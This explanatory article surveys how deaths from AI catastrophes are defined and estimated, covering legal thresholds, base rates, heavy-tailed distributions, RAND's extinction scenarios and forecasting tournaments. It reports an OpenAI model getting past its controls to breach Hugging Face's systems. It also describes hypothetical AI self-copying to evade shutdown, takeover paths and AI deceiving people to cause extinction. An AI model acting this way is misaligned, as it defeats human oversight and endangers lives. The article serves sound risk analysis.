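# How many people could AI kill short of extinction? Estimates for misuse, accidents, war and takeover

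## What counts as a mass-casualty AI event?

A mass-casualty AI event is one that kills at least dozens of people and in which an artificial intelligence system plays a material part. The term covers an attack by a small group that learned from a chatbot how to make a weapon, mass killing by a government, a war that starts from a false alarm, an industrial accident, and a conflict with AI systems that their operators can no longer stop. Much of the public argument about AI concerns human extinction. The largest possible death toll short of extinction is more than 100 million times the smallest toll that meets this definition.

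People who discuss "AI catastrophe" often don't say how many deaths they mean. Two forecasters may both give it a 5% chance while one has 50 deaths in mind and the other 800 million. They may also disagree about which deaths count as caused by AI.

### A ladder of death tolls

The lowest threshold in common use comes from American state law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

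New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, now has the same threshold as California's SB 53. The December 2025 version set it at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate has "more than fifty people", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two states share one definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, also used 100, and nothing in the technology makes 50 a natural boundary.

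Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a study of AI-enabled terrorism at Harvard's Belfer Center, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his group adopted the same threshold because frontier AI laws use it. An event can meet this threshold without killing anyone. It could be a cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property and hurts nobody, or an attack that seriously injures 51 people.

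OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses to decide which AI capabilities need special safeguards, uses the term "severe harm" for anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it classified its model Astra in *Path to Astra*, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that a rewrite was under way.

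OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements, covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. This definition is slightly narrower than the Californian statute's because it leaves out serious injuries. OpenAI therefore has two definitions whose death tolls differ by a factor of at least 40, and a reader who sees "catastrophic" in an OpenAI document needs to know which one applies.

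Above the thousands, the thresholds come from researchers and forecasters. Forecasts of human-caused epidemics commonly start at 100,000 deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the same figure as the low end of its range for the toll of a single such epidemic. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, treats 10,000 deaths as too few for a global catastrophe and 10 million as clearly enough, and leaves the boundary between the two open. A forecasting tournament in 2022 set its threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. The last two thresholds are the death of most people and the death of everyone. Even a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave some 80 million people alive, more than the present population of the United Kingdom.

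The table sets each rung against a world population of about 8.2 billion.

| Deaths | Who uses the figure | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | California and New York law; OpenAI, for legal compliance; Belfer Center researchers | 1 in 160 million |
| Thousands | OpenAI, for "severe harm" | 1 in 4 million, at 2,000 deaths |
| 100,000 | Forecasters of epidemics | 1 in 82,000 |
| 10 million | Bostrom and Ćirković, for a global catastrophe | 1 in 820 |
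| 820 million | The forecasting tournament of 2022 | 1 in 10 |
| More than 4.1 billion | Writers on the collapse of civilisation | More than half |
| 8.2 billion | Writers on extinction | Everyone |

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The same death toll can result from different causes. The main pathways differ in who intends the harm and whether anyone can still stop it.

In misuse, a person, group or state intends the harm and uses AI to cause it. One example is the explosion that killed people at the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. According to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026), the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion.

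In an accident, nobody intends the harm. An AI system fails, or people rely on it wrongly, while they could still switch it off. For instance, a chemical plant's control software might misread a pressure sensor and keep a valve shut while the operators trust the display.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably stop them. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its developer ordered a shutdown. Legal and company definitions are broader. SB 53 covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, even briefly, and OpenAI also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Some incidents in 2026 fall between the strict and broad definitions. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model got past its controls and breached the systems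 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI could still halt the work. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training afterwards.

Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, and it has three possible outcomes. In a complete takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals hold effectively all power and humans cannot take it back. For example, one network of systems might run every army and power grid and obey nobody. In a partial takeover, the systems hold lasting power over some territory, institutions or infrastructure while humans keep the rest. A government might then have to bargain with the systems that run its ports. In a failed takeover, humans defeat the systems, for example when soldiers destroy the data centres behind AI-directed drones that have held several military bases for a month. None of these terms implies a particular number of deaths, since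 a failed attempt that led to a long war could kill more people than a complete takeover that met no resistance.

Real events may also cross from one pathway into another. If a criminal group told a model to disable one hospital's computers, that would be misuse. It would become loss of control if the model went on to disable the computers at every hospital in the country despite an order to stop.

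The statutes cover only some of these cases. SB 53 applies only if the frontier model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The AGORA text also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. On that wording, the definition does not cover the accident at the chemical plant, however many people it kills, or a lawful American military strike on targets that AI selected. Even below the Act's threshold, a developer must report any loss of control that injures or kills someone.

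### Three choices that change the count

People who agree on the facts of an event can still disagree about how many deaths to attribute to AI, and the largest source of disagreement is how strict the causal test should be. If AI must be the sole cause, hardly any attack will count, because a person chose to carry it out. California's test requires a material contribution. An earlier version of the RAISE Act was stricter and required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Another method is to estimate how much AI raised the probability of the event and attribute only that increase to AI, as Righetti does when he compares the yearly chance of an epidemic attack with and without advanced AI help.

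Causation is easily confused with blame, especially in war. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) concerns militaries that rely on AI software for surveillance and targeting, and its headline blames governments. That may well be right, but it doesn't determine whether the deaths count as caused by AI, because a government can be entirely to blame for a strike that it would never have ordered without the software.

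None of the legal or company definitions above subtracts the lives that AI saves. Whether a definition should do so depends on the decision it informs. A health ministry deciding whether to adopt AI in its hospitals needs the net figure. A developer deciding whether to block a model from helping with nerve agents does not, because a better cancer test doesn't make a gas attack less deadly, and the block doesn't affect the test. The decision is harder when the safeguard itself would stop AI from saving some lives. Casper points out that a model able to help with legitimate virology can probably also help with experiments that create harmful pathogens, so a developer who removes the danger also removes some of the benefit. The calculation should then include the lives that this research would have saved.

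The laws of both states, like OpenAI's compliance document, also require the deaths to come from a single incident. A diagnostic tool that wrongly reassures one patient a month in each of a thousand clinics could kill more people than a bomb, but those deaths would not qualify because they come from many separate incidents. There is a case for counting such deaths separately, because a sudden disaster overwhelms hospitals and may spread, while a regulator who notices a slow harm has time to correct it. But scattered deaths among people who were already ill are hard to notice.

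A hypothetical case shows how much these choices change the total. In one year, a group uses a general-purpose model to plan the release of a toxic gas in a city, and 2,000 people die within a day. Analysts judge that the group had a 2% chance of success without the model and an 8% chance with it. That same year, clinics let the same model sort patients without supervision, and its errors cause 3,000 deaths, one at a time. Its correct diagnoses save 4,000 people whose illnesses doctors would have missed.

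The model raised the chance of the gas attack from 2% to 8%, so it contributed 75% of the risk. Under the proportional method, AI therefore accounts for 1,500 of the 2,000 deaths. The other 500 reflect the one in four successful attacks of this kind that would have succeeded without the model, not particular victims who would have died anyway.

| How the gas attack counts | Sudden deaths only | Sudden and slow deaths | Sudden deaths, minus lives saved | Sudden and slow deaths, minus lives saved |
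|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because AI was not the sole cause | 0 | 3,000 | −4,000 | −1,000 |
| In proportion to the added likelihood | 1,500 | 4,500 | −2,500 | 500 |
| In full, because AI contributed | 2,000 | 5,000 | −2,000 | 1,000 |

All twelve totals rest on the same facts, and they run from 5,000 deaths to a net 4,000 lives saved. Subtracting lives saved from the sudden deaths alone is hard to justify on any view, because it counts AI's scattered benefits but ignores its scattered harms. Under SB 53, the gas attack counts if the model gave expert-level help that was not publicly accessible in similar form, and its death toll is 40 times the threshold. The 3,000 deaths in clinics do not count. The proportional figure is the most informative for judging what AI added, but it is also the most sensitive to assumptions. If the analysts had put the group's unaided chance of success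 at 6% instead of 2%, AI's share would fall from 1,500 deaths to 500.

### The record to November 2026

AI has not been shown to have caused or contributed to any known event near the upper rungs of the ladder. In October 2026 Casper said that no major biological or chemical terrorism incident had yet occurred. The broadest recent count of deaths outside war comes from Tech Against Terrorism. It links more than 70 deaths to over 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or commit violence, according to *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report published by Novinky.cz in November 2026. The total exceeds 50 only because it adds up separate attacks, and the single-incident rule would test each attack alone. The count also includes attacks in which AI was used, whether or not it provided uplift, meaning an increase in the attacker's chance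 of success. Some of the attackers might have killed as many people without AI. In war, where AI software already helps to choose targets, the causal test alone can determine whether the count is zero or includes every death in a strike.

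## How can deaths be estimated for events that have never happened?

An insurer can estimate next year's deaths from house fires using the number of deaths in previous years. Nobody can do this for the largest AI catastrophes, because no known AI-related event has killed nearly that many people. Analysts instead count past catastrophes of other kinds, split a future event into stages and estimate each one, ask experts for their judgement, or work through a scenario in detail to see what would stop it.

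### Historical base rates

A base rate is how often some kind of event has happened. To use one, an analyst needs a reasonably complete record of past events that resemble the future one.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated how often very large disasters have happened. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He then kept the events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity, equivalent to 82 million people today. Seventeen events qualify, and eleven of them have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

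An earlier draft, Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, contains the full list of eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. The Black Death killed 27% of humanity, the sixth-century Plague of Justinian 15%, the Second World War 3.1% and the 1918 influenza 2.2%.

Only the two plagues killed more than 10%, and both came before 1500. Steinhardt puts the chance of a catastrophe that size at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. He extrapolates from the trend in his data, where events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent, so he divides the 2% by ten. A direct count of two such events in the roughly 2,250 years the list covers gives slightly less than 0.1% a year. Two events are too few to settle which figure is better.

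Catastrophes in the record also seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, though Steinhardt thinks better reporting very likely explains part of this. No event on the list began after 1939. He suggests better food production and a long peace between the great powers may have lowered the rate. But even if the rate had stayed at 2% a year, there would be about a one in five chance of 80 years without such an event.

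None of the 17 events involved AI, so they may be a poor guide to its risks. Steinhardt argues that novelty alone is a poor reason to expect a catastrophe on this scale, because people have invented many technologies and none has directly caused one. He looks instead for properties that AI shares with past causes. Events that kill people worldwide either begin on a global or regional scale, as a change in climate does, or can spread through self-replication or human coordination. AI systems can copy themselves, and developers might train them to coordinate in large groups. He uses the historical record to estimate a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Because AI could spread in these ways, he adds 10 percentage points, based on his own judgement.

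Estimates based on past events can vary greatly depending on which class of events is used. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (May 2023), Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at nearly everything, would cause human extinction within 50 years. His estimates averaged about 0.005% when he treated it like other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids. They averaged 6.7%, more than 1,000 times higher, when he treated it like the arrival of a much more intelligent species and counted how many other species died out after such arrivals.

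An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero, so Freitas-Groff applies a standard statistical correction to a record with no catastrophes. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared without causing extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will cause it is 0.5/(*n* + 1). That chance is 6.25% after seven such inventions and 0.61% after 81. An analyst who counts broad categories of invention will therefore estimate a higher risk than one who counts every invention separately, even though both use the same history.

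### Heavy tails

A base rate tells an analyst how often an event might happen, but the expected deaths also depend on how large it would be. Death tolls from wars and epidemics have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large events account for much of the expected total. The simplest formula for such a tail is a power law:

P(deaths greater than *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)^*a*

Here *x*₀ is the smallest toll considered, and *a* determines how quickly larger tolls become rare. If *a* is 1, which is roughly what Steinhardt found for events above 1% of humanity, a toll ten times larger is a tenth as likely to be exceeded. If *a* is 0.5, it is about a third as likely. The deaths then grow faster than the probability shrinks, so each tenfold increase in the toll adds more to the expected total than the one before. When *a* is 1 or less, the formula has a finite average only if the toll has an upper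 limit, which for deaths is the number of people alive.

Suppose that a kind of event always kills at least 1,000 people and that *a* is 0.5, an illustrative value. Any toll the formula puts above 8.2 billion counts as the death of everyone.

| Deaths in one event | Share of events | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 million | 96.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 million to 100 million | 2.8% | 5.0% |
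| More than 100 million, with survivors | 0.28% | 44.5% |
| Everyone | 0.035% | 50.0% |

The median toll is 4,000 deaths, but the expected toll is about 5.7 million per event, more than 1,400 times the median. Events that kill over 100 million people account for 94% of the expected toll, although only one event in 316 is that large. Excluding extinction halves the expected toll to 2.9 million, and events that kill over 100 million still account for 89% of it.

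The median is a sensible estimate of how deadly the next event will probably be, but it is a bad guide to how much prevention is worth because it doesn't reflect how deadly the largest events are. Experience can mislead in the same way, since an analyst who had observed 100 of these events would have a 73% chance of never having seen one that killed more than 100 million people.

The expected toll is also very sensitive to *a*. If *a* is 1 instead of 0.5, the median falls from 4,000 to 2,000, but the expected toll falls from 5.7 million to about 17,000. Seventeen historical events are too few to estimate *a* precisely. A power law may also be the wrong curve. Steinhardt found a rate of about 8% a year for events killing at least 0.1% of humanity, while his curve implies 20%. Historians may have missed many of the smaller events, or the true distribution may be log-normal, a curve on which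 the largest events become rare faster than a power law predicts.

### Splitting an event into stages

Researchers can estimate deaths from an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps that may have happened before. A staged model estimates the number of attempts each year, the chance of passing each step, and the number of deaths if every step succeeds. One model of bioterrorism uses six such parameters.

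*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose expected toll can be estimated this way. A terrorist obtains instructions for a nerve agent from an AI model, makes the agent in a laboratory and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people. Suppose that two groups a year attempt something similar, half obtain usable instructions, a fifth of those make the agent, and a tenth of those release it effectively. That gives an average of 0.02 successful attacks a year. If a successful attack kills 500 people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. If AI help raised the laboratory success rate from a fifth to three-fifths, the expected toll would triple to 30.

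This structure shows where AI makes a difference and which safeguard would save the most lives. It also lets researchers test single steps, for example by measuring whether novices do better at laboratory work with a chatbot's help. But the analyst needs the chance that a group that has passed the earlier steps will also pass the next one, and can easily use the average for all groups by mistake.

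Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can greatly underestimate the chance that an attack succeeds. In a hypothetical attack with five steps, one group in ten is skilled and has a 90% chance at each step, and the rest have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 18%, and multiplying the five averages together gives one success in about 5,300 attempts. The true figure is about one in 17, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled groups, which have a high chance at every step.

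A staged model can also underestimate the danger because it leaves out some routes to an attack. For example, a group that can't make one weapon may steal it or choose another. But an analyst who leaves out a difficult step will overestimate the danger.

### Expert judgement

Experts can consider evidence that can't be put into a formula, including evidence about how AI is changing. Expert forecasting requires a precise question, with a death toll, a deadline and a test for whether AI caused the deaths. It also requires people whose accuracy has been checked. Freitas-Groff cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

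Forecasters improve by learning whether they were right, and they get almost no such feedback on catastrophes that may happen once in several centuries or never. A good record of forecasting elections and prices is some evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Freitas-Groff notes that most people find probabilities near zero especially hard to judge.

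A survey's headline figure can also differ severalfold depending on how analysts combine the answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of some event at 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The ordinary average is 3.7%, which mostly reflects the highest answer. The median is 1%, and the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 0.5%.

### Scenario analysis and the RAND study

In scenario analysis, researchers describe how an event would unfold and look for whatever would prevent it. RAND, an American research organisation that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, applied the method to human extinction in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

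Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. To try to disprove it, they set aside whether AI would attempt to cause extinction and examined whether it could do so through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate warming of the climate.

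Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. Vermeer still calls the result cataclysmic.

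The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that the species could eventually recover from a minimum of a few thousand. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, and AI might spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them separately.

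Deliberate warming came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas carbon dioxide would leave survivors able to move towards the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

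In all three cases, an AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people until it was too late, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The last is a serious obstacle today, since power stations and data centres would shut down as their workers died. The Sociable also reports the team's warning that combining methods could get round some of the limits. For instance, a less lethal pathogen would be enough if nuclear strikes then hit the survivors of the pandemic.

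These obstacles explain why some people would probably survive, but they do little to limit deaths short of extinction. The pathogen that leaves 800,000 survivors kills about 8.2 billion people, and in RAND's analysis that still falls short of extinction. RAND gave no probability or expected toll for such outcomes because it was answering a yes-or-no question about extinction.

Scenario analysis is also limited to the scenarios that analysts think of. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects that a more capable AI need not keep to the three methods RAND examined. It adds that an AI could take control without first killing everyone, and gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI in secure control would then have unlimited time to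 cause extinction if that were its goal. This is a good objection to treating RAND's three cases as a complete test. It doesn't show that any particular fourth method would work, and the Observatory concedes that its own scenario is speculative.

### Combining scenarios with insurers' estimates

Scenarios describe causes in detail but usually lack numbers. Carpenter and his co-authors propose combining them with the loss-estimation methods of insurers, who usually lack scenarios for new technologies. They cite as a precedent an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning.

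Under the proposal, an agency writes a detailed account of one AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency multiplies the two, adds the result to the estimates for events that have already happened, publishes everything and starts on the next scenario. Over time, the estimates come to include catastrophes that nobody had previously imagined.

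Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters is meant to restrain alarm. Writers who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to think it likely, but underwriters who had no part in writing it can still give it a probability close to zero. A detailed story may also show where someone could have intervened.

Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that an analyst who relies mainly on observed events will estimate lower losses than one who adds imagined events. But they use the estimate that combines both kinds of event as the benchmark, so the comparison can't prove that this estimate is closer to the truth. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If all the underwriters are too optimistic, adding scenarios will repeat the error. The average loss must also be finite, and it may not be under a heavy-tailed distribution unless losses are capped.

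The co-authors acknowledge that their model treats catastrophes as independent, even though one successful attack may inspire others and a failed power grid can bring down other systems. They add that published scenarios could give attackers ideas, and that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people had prepared for, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

### Are the numbers false precision?

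*Dark Speculation* also makes the strongest case against putting numbers on such events. A regulator assessing a new drug knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often the drug causes it, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. Probabilities divide likelihood among possible outcomes, so they lose much of their meaning when the outcomes are unknown, and a forecast of 3.7% then suggests knowledge that nobody has. Vermeer's team doubted that forecasts of extinction from AI were of much value to policymakers. Some large reviews are cautious as well. RAND (2024), in an assessment of six global threats that included AI, estimated likelihood only "where feasible", and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, reports experts' judgements only where they exist.

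Carpenter and his co-authors reply that people can still make estimates for the catastrophes they can describe, as long as nobody mistakes the sum of those estimates for the whole risk. They point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count the harms of drugs.

Officials also have to decide how much to spend on preventing such deaths, even if they refuse to estimate them. Suppose a programme costing $1 billion a year would halve the expected deaths from some threat. If the threat causes 20,000 expected deaths a year, each life saved costs $100,000. If it causes 20, each costs $100 million. An official who rejects the programme without making an estimate is still acting as though expected deaths were closer to 20 a year.

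Freitas-Groff considers a related complaint, that each side will pick the class of past events that suits it. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low figure. In his own comparison, the high figures depend heavily on the analogy with humans' effect on other species, so a critic can attack that analogy directly.

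The objection is strong against a single figure for expected deaths, but much weaker against a range with stated assumptions. Expected deaths depend on the deadliest possible events, for which there is the least evidence. The probability of exceeding a fixed toll, such as 100,000 deaths or a tenth of humanity, is still uncertain, but it doesn't depend on how far the deadliest events could exceed that toll. Forecasters usually ask about AI catastrophe using fixed tolls like these.

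## How likely do forecasters think such a catastrophe is?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict rare events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people how likely catastrophes with specified death tolls were. About half of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI or other global threats.

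### The tournament of 2022

Participants made their own forecasts and refined them with a team over four stages. They also wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for them. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, the prizes were meant to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The institute could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest.

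The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts (29 on extinction). The institute defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than everyone dying.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
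| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce extinction risks. Superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at about 9%, which is close to the historical rate. Steinhardt's two estimates of that rate imply chances of about 14% and 7% over the same 78 years.

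The teams argued about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Doubters said that millions of people live in remote places, and that killing them would take a lot of resources and gain an AI system little. Others replied that there were many possible methods, including pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and that a system might need to succeed only once. Some added that AI systems might fight each other for resources and kill people as bystanders. The point about remote communities is a good argument against extinction, but it has little bearing on whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity, since that many people could die in cities alone.

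It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to AI or to distant dates. In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts by this score, only five people, gave a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

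If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be only weak evidence about which group is right. The superforecasters put the chance of that outcome at 99.99% and the AI experts at 99.65%, so it would shift the odds towards the superforecasters by about a third of 1%.

### How much of the risk leaves survivors?

Both groups seem to have thought a catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Subtracting each group's median forecast for extinction from its median for catastrophe leaves 9 of the AI experts' 12 percentage points and 1.75 of the superforecasters' 2.13.

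This subtraction gives only a rough figure, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 3%, 11% and 2%, respectively. The medians are 12% and 3%, as in the tournament, and the difference is 9 points. But the median gap between an expert's own two answers is 1 point, and two of the three experts think at least three in four catastrophes would end in extinction. The subtraction also assumes that every extinction would count as a catastrophe, but a decline to extinction over several decades might never kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

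The general pattern is better supported than the exact figure. In both groups and at all three dates, the median forecast for extinction is at most a quarter of the median for catastrophe. The same is true by 2100 among the top reciprocal scorers.

Survivable catastrophes could be more likely than extinction and still account for fewer expected deaths. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, including a 3% chance of extinction. At today's population, the 3% contributes 246 million expected deaths. The other 9% contributes at least 74 million, because every survivable catastrophe of this size kills at least 820 million people. The two contributions are equal if these catastrophes kill a third of humanity on average. The tournament's two questions don't distinguish between death tolls ranging from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone,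 so nobody can tell from the answers which contribution is larger.

### Why sceptics and the concerned did not converge

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were all subject experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

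Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term means extinction or a collapse of civilisation and doesn't correspond to a particular death toll. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

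Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Severe harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction.

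Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Demonstrations of harmful power-seeking and new lethal technologies mattered most to the sceptics. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds.

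The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned began from the extinction of other large animals after humans arrived, the analogy behind Freitas-Groff's highest estimates, and were readier to rely on arguments with many steps. One reader of the study commented that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade careful forecasters who had little to lose by accepting it. That is a fair reason to doubt the 20%, but it gives less support to the 0.12%, because a weak argument for a danger is not evidence that the danger is tiny.

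### What has changed since

The tournament's forecasts stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (September 2026) still quoted the superforecasters' figures, alongside a 2023 forecast in which nine people put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or that AI had changed the world just as profoundly. Under this assumption, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. Someone who shares the superforecasters' reasoning but has since become sure that such AI is coming would therefore raise their extinction estimate about fourfold.

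There is now much more evidence of AI progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, described one test in a lecture in Toronto that November. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the test consists of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, and AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke.

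The sceptics of 2023 said demonstrations would move them more than theory, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a partial demonstration. In the published version of the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin compare it to a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. However, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

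### Probabilities stated in 2026

Several researchers gave their own estimates in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)", though Axios points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

| Who, and when in 2026 | Event | Period | Probability |
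|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Paul Christiano, November | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano, November | AI is able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One year | 1 in 3 |
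| Paul Christiano, November | AI takeover, if developers take the fastest and easiest path | Not stated | About 50% |

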